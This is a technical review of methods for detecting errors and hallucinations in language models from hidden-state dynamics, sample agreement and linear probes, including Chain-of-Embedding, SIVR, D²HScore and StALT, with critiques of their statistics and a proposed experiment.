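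*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 sampled answers per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate agreement, however, and when Ding shuffled the options, some of the agreement proved to come from a preference for certain positions. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used a similar format to test a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on questions that depend on a definition the model hasn't seen. Disagreement across ten samples was also a weak signal of error there, with an AUROC of 0.616.

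*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) observes that instruction-tuned models may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain, and proposes fine-tuning them to give more diverse answers. This might restore some of the missing variation where post-training has suppressed real uncertainty, but it would not help where the model has learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact.

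Another option is to look for disagreement between models. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a false answer. Ding's results are less encouraging, since GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong option more often than chance in two of three comparisons. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, where two wrong models can differ in many more ways.

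## Does an answer's path through the layers show that it is wrong?

A monitor can avoid sampling several answers by measuring how the hidden states of a single answer change from the first layer to the last. If a model processes wrong answers differently from right ones, the path these states take through the layers might differ in length or shape.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, borrow a hypothesis from psychology. People make more mistakes when they answer quickly and intuitively than when they deliberate, so by analogy a model's wrong answers should take a more direct path through the layers than its right ones. The analogy is loose, because every token passes through the same layers whether the answer is right or wrong, but the prediction can be tested.

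### Chain-of-Embedding

At each layer, Wang and colleagues average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. A model with N layers then gives N + 1 points, h₀ to h_N, where h₀ comes from before the first layer. They call this sequence the Chain-of-Embedding, or CoE. For each step between adjacent layers, they compute a length and an angle:

Mₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ and Aₗ = the angle between hₗ and hₗ₊₁.

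They also compute the same two quantities directly between h₀ and h_N, here written M* and A*, and use them to scale the averages:

Mag = (1/N) Σ Mₗ/M* and Ang = (1/N) Σ Aₗ/A*.

The lengths Mₗ add up to the path length through the layers, so N × Mag is the ratio of the path length to the straight-line distance between the two ends. A straight path has a ratio of 1. Without dividing by the straight-line distance, an answer whose first and last points are far apart would seem to have an unusually long path. N × Ang is the corresponding ratio for changes of direction.

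The first of the two scores is the difference, CoE-R = Mag − Ang. The second, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow in a plane, with length Mₗ and angle Aₗ, and takes the length of the average arrow:

CoE-C = (1/N) |Σ Mₗ exp(iAₗ)|.

CoE-C uses the unscaled lengths and angles, but only the differences between the angles affect it, because adding the same angle to every step rotates all the arrows together and leaves the length of their average unchanged. When those differences are small, CoE-C is roughly the average step length. Consistent with this, magnitude alone came within 2.4 points of CoE-C's AUROC in every domain on three of the four models for which Wang and colleagues tested the components separately.

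The original evidence comes from Qwen2-7B on four datasets, covering competition mathematics, university-level theorems, general knowledge and reading comprehension. On all four, correct answers had larger magnitudes and smaller angles than wrong ones. A high CoE score should therefore indicate a correct answer, and a monitor would raise an alarm when the score is low.

Across seven models, CoE-C had an average AUROC of 0.752 in mathematics, compared with 0.661 for the best alternative that also needed no labels. In the other three domains, CoE-C averaged 0.635 to 0.650, while the best alternatives averaged 0.552 to 0.593. Computing the score took about a millisecond, while generating the answer took more than twelve seconds.

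Wang and colleagues also used Llama-3-8B to compare CoE with the probe that Li and colleagues had trained on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the probe scored 0.835 and CoE-C scored 0.747. On two sets of mathematics problems, the probe fell to 0.475 and 0.460, while CoE-C scored 0.712 and 0.750. There was little reason to expect a probe trained on popular misconceptions to work on algebra, so this comparison mostly shows how badly a probe can transfer. Still, a fixed formula can't overfit to a training set, which would be an advantage if the pattern behind the formula held everywhere.

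### The pattern differs between models

Wang and colleagues' own results show that CoE-R can mislead. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, it rated wrong answers above correct ones more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.384, although CoE-C reached 0.772.

Later tests found that both scores can reverse. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.73 and CoE-C had 0.72. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same developer, both AUROCs were 0.29.

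Reversing the sign would turn 0.29 into 0.71, so the path contains information about correctness in both models. But an operator would need answers already marked right or wrong to find out which sign to use, and CoE was meant to work without them.

The sign can also change between tasks on the same model. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that CoE-R on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.661 on school mathematics in four languages but 0.323 on science questions. Detection improved consistently when they trained a logistic regression on the magnitude and angle, using labelled answers.

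The second problem they identify is that a right answer and a wrong one can have identical CoE-C scores but visibly different paths. Averaging over the steps discards where the movement occurred. Steps of length 1, 1 and 10 have the same average as three steps of length 4, even though most of the movement in the first path happens in the last step.

### SIVR

Srey and colleagues' own method, Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), assumes only that the spread of hidden states across layers is related to errors. A classifier learns the form of that relationship from labelled answers. SIVR also computes three numbers for each token, whereas CoE averages over the tokens.

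The first is the log-determinant of the covariance across layers,

v = log det(C + αI),

where C is the covariance of one token's hidden states and α is a small constant. Llama-3.1-8B provides only 33 hidden states per token, counting the one before the first layer, so 4,064 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of C + αI equal α and add the same fixed amount to every token's score. Differences in v therefore come entirely from the 32 directions that remain. This also makes v cheap to compute, because Srey and colleagues can get it from a 33-by-33 table of dot products and never have to build the 4,096-by-4,096 covariance.

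The second number is the circular variance, which ignores the lengths of the hidden states. It rescales each one to length 1, averages them, and subtracts the length of the average from 1:

c = 1 − ‖(1/(N+1)) Σ hₗ/‖hₗ‖‖.

If all the hidden states point the same way, c is 0. Srey and colleagues show that c depends only on S, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of layers:

c = 1 − √((1 + NS)/(N + 1)).

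For N = 32, c is 0.28 when the average similarity is 0.5 and 0.83 when the average is 0. Calculating c uses all 528 pairs of layers, whereas CoE uses only the 32 adjacent pairs.

They use both measures because the log-determinant alone can miss a wide but flat scatter. They support this choice with a proof that variation in length and variation in direction together set an upper limit on the log-determinant. But the proof concerns the covariance before α is added, and the determinant of that matrix is always zero with 33 points in 4,096 dimensions. The proof is therefore better read as motivation than as a result about the score they compute.

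The third number is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. Srey and colleagues call the three numbers collectively "internal variance", but entropy measures uncertainty in the output, not the spread of hidden states.

A fifty-token answer becomes a sequence of fifty triples. The full method adds the position of each token's hidden state along ten principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, so SIVR uses direction as well as spread. A small transformer takes the whole sequence and outputs the probability that the answer is wrong.

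Srey and colleagues use the false statement that Praia, the capital of Cape Verde, is a city in Portugal to illustrate why it helps to keep the sequence of log-determinant values. The log-determinant starts high, settles down, and then rises sharply at the word "Portugal". An average over the sentence would hide most of that rise.

They trained and tested a separate classifier on each of twelve datasets, five of which ask the model to judge whether a statement is true. Each dataset contains roughly 600 to 1,500 items, and they used 80% of them for training. The table shows the average AUROCs. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's nonlinear classifier, which uses the last token's hidden state, and TAD is a classifier trained on attention weights and token probabilities.

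| Method | Trained on labelled answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIVR | Yes | 0.809 | 0.795 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.767 | 0.747 |
| TAD | Yes | 0.758 | 0.783 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.692 | 0.689 |
| Average token entropy | No | 0.670 | 0.676 |
| CoE-C | No | 0.572 | 0.613 |
| CoE-R | No | 0.472 | 0.542 |

With 200 test answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about three points. Averaging over twelve datasets reduces this to about one point. SIVR's four-point lead over SAPLMA on the larger model is therefore probably real, but its lead over TAD on the smaller model is just over one point and could be due to chance.

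SIVR is also faster than sampling methods such as semantic entropy. On trivia questions with Llama-3.2-3B, SIVR took 0.26 seconds per question and semantic entropy took 5.20 seconds.

### How much of SIVR's accuracy comes from spread?

The comparison with CoE and semantic entropy doesn't isolate the value of spread, because SIVR also has labels, output entropy, principal components and a sequence model. Srey and colleagues trained the same transformer on different subsets of the inputs, with these average AUROCs:

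| Input for each token | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant and circular variance | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| The same two, plus entropy | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.763 |
| Ten principal components | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.747 |
| Whole hidden state | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.755 |
| All of SIVR's inputs | 0.809 | 0.795 | 0.781 |

Two measures of spread per token come within five points of the whole hidden state on every model, and within about one point on Llama-3.2-3B, even though the hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Adding entropy improves the result by about one point on the Llama models and five points on Ministral.

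Adding spread and entropy to the ten principal components raises the AUROC by 3.4 to 5.9 points. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from spread, because no version combines entropy and the principal components without spread.

The choice of sequence model also matters about as much as the spread measures. SAPLMA uses the hidden state of one token, while a transformer given the full hidden states of all tokens has an AUROC 2.1 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.4 higher on Llama-3.2-3B. When Srey and colleagues replaced SIVR's transformer with a recurrent network and kept all its inputs, the AUROC fell by 4.9 points on Llama-3.2-3B and 4.3 on Ministral, and SIVR did worse than a transformer given only the hidden states.

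A model that processes a whole sequence can also learn the sequence's length. This could inflate the results on the trivia and science questions, where Srey and colleagues graded answers by ROUGE-L, which penalises length. On the trivia questions with Llama-3.2-3B, SIVR's AUROC was 0.847 for short answers and 0.994 for long ones. Srey and colleagues suggest that signs of error are more pronounced in longer answers. Alternatively, ROUGE-L may mark nearly all long answers wrong, which would make its grades easy to predict.

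The transfer tests used Ministral and seven question-answering datasets, with the classifier trained on one dataset and tested on another. The average AUROC for whole hidden states fell to 0.494, which is chance. Spread plus entropy fell less, to 0.606, and beat a classifier based on attention (about 0.56). Full SIVR scored 0.587, so adding the principal components made detection slightly worse on new datasets, although it had helped when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

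This supports Srey and colleagues' claim that spread and entropy transfer better than the hidden states themselves. But 0.606 is low, and untrained methods did better on the same seven datasets. In their main results, the average token entropy of the answer has a mean AUROC of 0.644 and semantic entropy has 0.663, though the test answers may not be exactly the same. An operator with no labelled answers for a new task would apparently have done better with token entropy than with a classifier trained on a different task.

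Since entropy is one of the classifier's three inputs, it may also account for much of the transfer. Srey and colleagues didn't test whether the spread measures transfer without entropy, so their results don't show whether spread across layers transfers at all.

The SIVR paper describes two typical mistakes. SIVR misses errors when one decisive word is wrong and the rest of the answer is fluent, because the spread may not rise enough at that word. The decisive word did stand out in the Praia example, but evidently that doesn't always happen. SIVR also raises false alarms on correct answers that contain rare names or technical terms.

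### Spread within a layer and drift between layers

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D²HScore*, return to a fixed formula that uses no labels. It combines spread over tokens within each layer with movement between layers. To measure the spread, which they call dispersion, they compute the average distance of the answer's hidden states from their centre at each layer, then average the results over layers.

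For the movement part, called drift, they select the tokens at each layer that receive the most attention from the answer's final token. (Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the update of a later one.) They average the selected tokens' hidden states and measure how far this average moves between adjacent layers:

drift = (1/(N − 1)) Σ ‖kₗ₊₁ − kₗ‖,

where kₗ is the average at layer l. Because the selection can change from layer to layer, drift may be large even when no token's hidden state has moved much. If attention switches from a name to a number, the average moves as well.

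D²HScore rescales both parts to between 0 and 1 and weights them equally. Setting the range for the rescaling requires a collection of answers, but they don't need to be labeled. On one test model, selecting 40% to 50% of the tokens worked better than using all of them.

Ding and colleagues expect wrong answers to have less dispersion and less drift, because they think a good answer develops varied content and refines it from layer to layer. This is the opposite of the guess that hidden states scatter when a model has no fact to retrieve. On school arithmetic with Llama-3.1-8B, both measures were lower for wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.74 for dispersion alone and 0.76 for drift alone. On the same model and benchmark, Furuya and Tanimura measured a quantity closely related to drift, the average size of the layer-to-layer changes for individual tokens. As a score for correctness, it had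 an AUROC of only 0.38.

In the main tests, D²HScore had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 combinations of model and English-language benchmark, but its lead varied widely. On university-level theorems with a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it scored 0.764 and the best alternative scored 0.518. In five of the 14 wins, its lead was less than 0.01. Its highest score, 0.985, came from a reading-comprehension test on which nearly every method exceeded 0.91.

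On all four models for which Ding and colleagues report the two parts separately, the combined score beat the better part by 0.6 to 2.4 points. They tested D²HScore only against untrained methods that use one answer, so these results don't show how it compares with semantic entropy or a trained probe.

### Movement from token to token

CoE and drift follow an answer from layer to layer. The hidden states also move from one token to the next, and Furuya and Tanimura combine the two kinds of movement in a score called StALT, short for Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition. For token t at layer l, they compute

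T(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖ and D(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖.

T is the distance from the previous token's hidden state at the same layer, and D is the size of the layer's update. At each token, they convert the updates into weights over layers,

w(t, l) = exp(D(t, l)/τ) / Σₖ exp(D(t, k)/τ),

and StALT is the weighted sum Σₗ w(t, l) T(t, l), averaged over tokens.

The constant τ controls how concentrated the weights are, and Furuya and Tanimura set it to 1. Because the weights are exponential, a layer with an update of size 20 gets about 3,000 times the weight of a layer with an update of size 12. They got almost identical results when they put all the weight on the layer with the largest update. In practice, StALT finds the layer that changes each token most and measures how far that layer's hidden state has moved since the previous token.

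StALT is a score designed for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Correct answers tended to have higher scores. On MATH-500, StALT had an AUROC of 0.78 on Qwen3-1.7B, 0.69 on Qwen3-4B and 0.74 on Qwen3-8B. It was much weaker on two models without this kind of reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56.

StALT's performance also depends on the type of question. On a multiple-choice exam, its AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.80 in science and engineering subjects but 0.69 in subjects such as law and history. StALT may therefore be better at detecting failed reasoning than confabulation.

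Counting an answer's tokens predicted correctness about as well as StALT did. Reasoning models tend to write more when they get a problem wrong, so shorter answers are more likely to be correct. On the three Qwen3 models, StALT beat the token count in nine of fifteen comparisons, tied in four and lost in two. On the other two reasoning models, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b, the token count did better in all ten comparisons. Furuya and Tanimura found that StALT still predicted correctness among answers of similar length, but they checked this on only one model and dataset.

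They also argue that the signal lies in the size of the movement and not in its direction, because replacing distances with cosine similarities gave AUROCs well below 0.5. This doesn't follow, because a score with an AUROC well below 0.5 separates right answers from wrong ones once its sign is reversed. On school arithmetic with Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity between successive tokens had an AUROC of 0.16, or 0.84 with the sign reversed, compared with 0.81 for StALT. Successive hidden states were less similar in direction in correct answers than in wrong ones. On MATH-500 the reversed cosine score was weaker than StALT, at 0.64 against 0.74.

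Furuya and Tanimura also tested whether StALT depends on how much reasoning a model has to do. They included more and more of a worked solution in Qwen3-4B's prompt and found that the score fell among both correct and wrong answers. With the full solution, the overall average nevertheless returned almost to its original level, because more answers were correct and correct answers have higher scores.

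In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the test problems. Accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily, so a threshold chosen before fine-tuning would have raised more alarms even though the model was making fewer mistakes. So even when the score ranks one model's answers well, its absolute level isn't a stable measure of reliability.

### Spread in attention

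A related measure uses attention weights instead of hidden states. In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) compute the entropy of each layer's attention weights for each generated token. This entropy is low when attention concentrates on a few earlier tokens and high when it is spread over many. They then take the standard deviation of these entropies across layers. They hypothesize that attention varies more erratically from layer to layer when reasoning fails.

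They tested small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, comparing a logistic regression trained on attention features with one trained on output probabilities and entropy. The attention features raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.699 on school arithmetic with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 0.582 to 0.658 on MATH-500 with the 3-billion-parameter model. The second result is based on 254 answers.

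The attention features also included the mean and maximum attention entropy, which More and Pawar single out as having large weights in the classifier. They don't report an AUROC for the standard deviation alone. The maximum could partly reflect the length of the answer, since the entropy of attention over k earlier tokens can reach ln k, a limit that rises as the text gets longer.

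## Can spread catch answers that are wrong but confident?

A fabricated citation can read as smoothly as a real one, and the model may give it a high probability and repeat it whenever asked. The strong claim for spread is about errors like this. Hendricks argues that the hidden states of confident confabulations differ from those of true answers in their scatter but not in their average. If so, a spread score might catch errors that a linear probe misses.

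### Hendricks's experiment

The evidence is a small exploratory study of one model on about 124 prompts, ranging from ordinary factual questions to questions built on increasingly false premises. Hendricks sorted the answers into correct answers, confident confabulations, and objections to the false premise. "Confident" here describes how an answer reads, not the probability of its tokens.

Hendricks then tracked the change in the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it produced each answer, along with a change in cosine similarity that reflects how much the hidden state moves from step to step. Neither differed significantly on average between correct answers and confabulations (p ≈ 0.28 for entropy and 0.37 for cosine). But the absolute size of the cosine change was 0.58 standard deviations larger for confabulations (p ≈ 0.005), and its variance was about seven times as large.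 Single signals had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, and the best linear combination reached 0.72.

The non-significant difference in means (p = 0.37) doesn't show that the means are equal. The effect of 0.58 on absolute size, with a p-value of 0.005, implies roughly 50 answers per group, if the groups were of equal size and Hendricks used an ordinary t-test. With groups that small, a p-value of 0.37 corresponds to a mean shift of about 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.58. The true shift in the mean could therefore be as large as the effect on absolute size that Hendricks treats as the main finding.

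The AUROC of 0.72 is also uncertain. With 50 answers per group, its 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.82. The true value is probably below 0.72, because Hendricks reports no test on prompts left out of the fitting.

The variance ratio probably depends on a few extreme answers. For two Gaussians with the same mean, a ratio of 7 would produce a difference in absolute size of about 1.1 standard deviations, nearly twice what Hendricks found. The arctangent formula would also give an AUROC of 0.77 from the cosine change alone. Hendricks attributes the variance gap to long tails and outliers. In an extreme case, if 90% of confabulations scattered exactly as true answers do and the other 10% had 61 times the variance, the overall ratio would still be 7, but the AUROC would be only 0.54.

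### Did the experiment test for a direction?

Hendricks concludes that confabulation doesn't move the model in any consistent direction, but neither measurement could have revealed one. A cosine change measures how much a hidden state turns, not which way. If every false answer turned the hidden state towards one axis and every true answer turned it by the same angle towards another, the cosine changes would be identical, yet a linear probe would separate the answers perfectly. Hendricks would have had to fit a probe to the hidden states to test for a direction.

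*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence that wrong answers lack a direction of their own. Kazei compared refusals with wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature was present in every refusal and could trigger a refusal's opening words. Kazei found no equivalent for wrong answers among 32,768 features, only features for topics, phrasing and formatting. However, the dictionary accounts for only about half of the variation in these hidden states, and a comparison with refusals may miss a direction that separates wrong answers from correct ones.

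Kazei's results also cast doubt on Hendricks's inference that hidden states before generation don't predict the outcome. Hendricks based this on finding no significant differences between the groups' states at that point. In Kazei's results for Qwen3-1.7B, a linear probe on the hidden state just before the first generated token distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944.

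### Confabulations or strange prompts?

In Hendricks's data, many of the confabulations came from false-premise prompts, while correct answers presumably came mostly from ordinary questions. The standard deviation of the cosine change rose from about 0.009 on ordinary questions to 0.024 on prompts at the fourth of five fabrication levels. That is a variance ratio of about 7.1, close to the ratio between confabulations and correct answers. The type of prompt could therefore account for all of the extra scatter among confabulations.

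Hendricks considers the rise in scatter across levels the strongest evidence that scatter reflects confabulation. But strange prompts would produce the same rise if they disturbed the hidden states regardless of how the model answered.

One of Hendricks's comparisons comes closer to holding the type of prompt fixed. Given a false premise, the model sometimes confabulated and sometimes objected. The signed cosine change distinguished these two responses with an AUROC of 0.68, better than any single signal did at separating confabulations from correct answers. Hendricks doesn't report how well the absolute value did on the same comparison.

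Kazei controls for this problem by training classifiers on the question alone, using its words, length, dates and subject, and crediting a probe only with what it adds. On Kazei's set of 784 questions, a correctness probe on Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. On two sets of trivia questions, the gain for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points. Hendricks's scores have not been compared with question-only classifiers.

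Hendricks suggests that a running variance or path length, computed over an answer's tokens, would do much better than 0.72. The study didn't measure either, and its sevenfold ratio applies across prompts, not within answers.

### What probes add to output confidence

Token probabilities already reveal many errors, so a useful probe has to find others. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measures how much linear probes add to these probabilities when models predict the next token of Wikipedia text. It measures error as the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model twice gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0.11 if that token comes next and at least 2.30 if another one does. The model is equally confident both times, so the probe has to distinguish the two cases.

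Carmichael fits a regression that predicts each token's loss from the highest token probability and the length of the hidden-state vector. It then trains a linear probe on the hidden state to predict whether the loss is higher than the regression predicts. The final measure is the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss after removing what the highest token probability and vector length explain.

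On the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation was 0.514 without the controls and 0.289 with them. Across 14 models, the controls reduced the correlation by an average of 60.3%. By this measure, most of what an ordinary probe detects is therefore already available from the output.

Carmichael also applied a stricter control by training a small network to predict the loss from the model's final layer. The table shows how much of the correlation remained in six models. Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 in the middle column as too weak to count as a signal.

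| Model | Controlling for confidence and vector length | Also controlling for the final-layer predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |

The Pythia models allow a more controlled comparison because their developers trained them all in much the same way. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, while six other configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38. One of the three, Pythia 1.4B, had scored 0.314 early in training and lost the signal even as its predictions improved. Architecture isn't the only cause, despite the paper's title, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden-state size but very different scores.

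A model's hidden states may contain information about errors even if the model scores weakly on this measure. Llama 3.2 3B had one of the weakest scores in Carmichael's tests, yet Kazei's correctness probe made its largest gains on that model. The probe predicted whether a whole answer was correct, and Kazei controlled for the question's text but not for the model's confidence.

Carmichael also compared the probe with fixed formulas on GPT-2. The sum of a hidden state's squared coordinates had a correlation of −0.010, compared with 0.282 for a linear probe at the same layer. This is weak evidence against magnitude, because the near-zero correlation was almost inevitable. The sum of squares ranks tokens in exactly the same order as vector length, which Carmichael had already controlled for. The size of one hidden state also doesn't measure scatter or path length.

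The practical gain from the probes is small. When the probe and the confidence score each flagged 20% of GPT-2's tokens, the probe caught errors that confidence had missed, amounting to 14.9% of all errors. A random score would have caught 13.0%, because it would have flagged a fifth of the errors that confidence missed. On medical exam questions, the same figure for the Wikipedia-trained Qwen 2.5 7B probe was 13.4%. The model got 40% of those questions wrong, so a random score would have caught between 10% and 16%, depending on how many errors confidence caught. Carmichael didn't compute that baseline, and the probe may have done no better than chance.

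The probe failed on confidently wrong answers to TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 on three models, where chance is 0.5. The probe was trained to predict loss on Wikipedia, so these results don't show that a probe trained on confident false answers would also fail.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) uses a stronger baseline that combines the prompt, the answer's text, token probabilities and agreement among samples. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.004 or less when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers. There was little room for improvement, since for one model the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The gain was larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B over the fullest version of the baseline.

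### Errors that the model repeats

Tan and colleagues found confident errors another way, by selecting wrong answers that recurred in every sample. Semantic entropy fails on these errors, but classifiers trained on hidden states had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from different datasets. The classifiers were small neural networks, not linear probes. They can't have succeeded merely by predicting how much the samples would disagree, because disagreement didn't identify the errors.

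A classifier trained on a model's hidden states may not detect anything specific to that model's errors. Tan and colleagues gave answers from Qwen2.5-7B to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and trained a classifier on the smaller model's hidden states. It scored 0.813 on repeated errors, against 0.825 for a classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states. Much of the signal could come from how plausible the answer is to any model that processes it.

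*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that the course of a single run can reveal repeated errors. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over many rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers sampled three answers per question and counted an error as repeated if most of the samples agreed on it. Disagreement between samples had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.55 on these errors. A classifier given features from one run, such as when the model settled on each token and how its confidence changed at that point, scored 0.60 to 0.79. On one of the two models, average confidence was no better than chance, so the changes over time seem to matter. Hendricks hopes for this kind of result, but the features describe output confidence, not the spread of hidden states, and the classifier learned from labelled errors.

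Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call an error a confabulation if no change to the question's wording, the instruction or the sampling setting produces the right answer or an admission of uncertainty. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of these errors on average when some of the prompts invited the model to say "I don't know", although results varied greatly between detectors. Methods that used internal signals did best, but Kim and colleagues didn't compare spread with direction. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" reduced confabulations from 36% of wrong answers to 4%, mostly because the model then admitted uncertainty under at least one prompt.

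### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to select confident errors and then compare a hidden-state spread score with a linear probe on the same answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares probes with EigenScore and other sampling scores, and the best probe beats them by at least 0.367 AUROC in every test, but the study didn't select errors for confidence. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes a more relevant spread score, the variance of each hidden-state coordinate over ten sampled answers, and feeds it to a logistic probe. That tests a trained classifier on spread across samples, whereas Hendricks's proposal concerns movement within one answer.

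A decisive experiment would use ordinary questions without false premises. It would keep only answers that recur in every sample and have an average token probability of at least 0.95. It would then match each wrong answer with a right one of similar probability, length and subject, so token probability should have an AUROC near 0.5 at separating the two. Enough such errors probably exist, since the counts and repeat rate that Huang and colleagues reported imply about 1,200 for Qwen3-8B.

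The experimenter would use half of the questions to choose layers and fit a linear probe. On the other half, they would compare the probe with three spread scores: the variance of the hidden states across tokens, the path length per token and the absolute cosine change. Because the probe learns from labels, the comparison should also include a small classifier trained on the spread scores. With 600 wrong and 600 right answers in the test, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.014, small enough to detect a difference of five points.

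If Hendricks's claim is right, the probe's AUROC should stay near 0.5 while at least one spread score does clearly better. If the probe and the spread scores both work, the next step is to add the spread scores to the probe and see whether its AUROC rises.

Matching by subject is imperfect, but *HACK* offers a way to hold the question itself fixed. It starts with questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then changes the surrounding prompt until the model gives a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful. Linear probes trained on such errors under one kind of prompt lost less than five points when tested under another. Because the model has the knowledge, these errors aren't confabulations in the sense used here, but testing spread on them would show whether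 it detects confident errors when the topic can't explain the result.

Hendricks's original finding needs a different control that uses questions with strange but true premises. If correct answers to those questions scatter as widely as confabulations do, the sevenfold variance ratio came from the prompts.

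## Do linear probes already capture the signal?

A spread score is worth adding to a linear probe only if it catches errors that the probe misses. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim argue that a linear probe misses little, because the hidden states of true and false texts differ mainly in their means. Their probe had an average AUROC of 0.952, and detection fell to chance once they removed this difference.

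The high AUROC is good evidence that a linear probe works on the chosen texts. But we can't infer anything about spread from the fall to chance, because it would have happened however much the two groups differed in spread.

### A linear probe on paired texts

The experiment covered Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three datasets that match true texts with false ones. TruthfulQA supplied answers to questions, and HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial supplied replies in conversations. The models wrote nothing themselves. Each one processed the supplied text, and a classifier received the hidden state of the last token at whichever layer worked best. (Choosing layers from the training data alone and averaging five probes gave 0.954, so hindsight about layers didn't inflate the result.)

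The table gives AUROCs averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Regularised logistic regression is a linear probe whose training penalises the sum of the squared weights.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean-difference direction | 0.834 |
| The same, plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, not regularised | 0.928 |
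| Logistic regression, regularised | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |
| Regularised logistic regression after whitening | 0.790 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean-difference direction | 0.499 |

Every classifier here except the neural network is linear, so the rise from 0.834 to 0.952 comes entirely from weighting the coordinates better, not from measuring spread. For Gaussian groups with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.834 corresponds to group averages 1.37 standard deviations apart along the probe's axis, and 0.952 corresponds to 2.35. The line joining the two averages is therefore far from the best direction for separating the groups.

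### Why shrinkage helped and whitening hurt

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds a better direction by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse covariance, as Marks and Tegmark did. The direction is w = C⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where C is the covariance within the two groups. But C is hard to estimate. On TruthfulQA, each round of training used about 3,300 texts, fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates in a hidden state, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in hundreds of directions and the estimate of C has no inverse. With somewhat more data the inverse exists, but the smallest variances are underestimated, so the inverse gives those directions very large weights.

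Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a covariance that is the same in every direction:

C_λ = (1 − λ)C + λvI,

where v is the average variance and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that v = 1 and λ = 0.1. A direction with an estimated variance of 0.01 now has 0.109, so the inverse multiplies it by about 9 instead of 100. A direction with a variance of 4 hardly changes, since its multiplier goes from 0.25 to 0.27. Lee, Seo and Lim used a standard formula that chooses λ from the data. Shrinkage LDA closed 73% of the gap between the mean-difference direction and regularised logistic regression.

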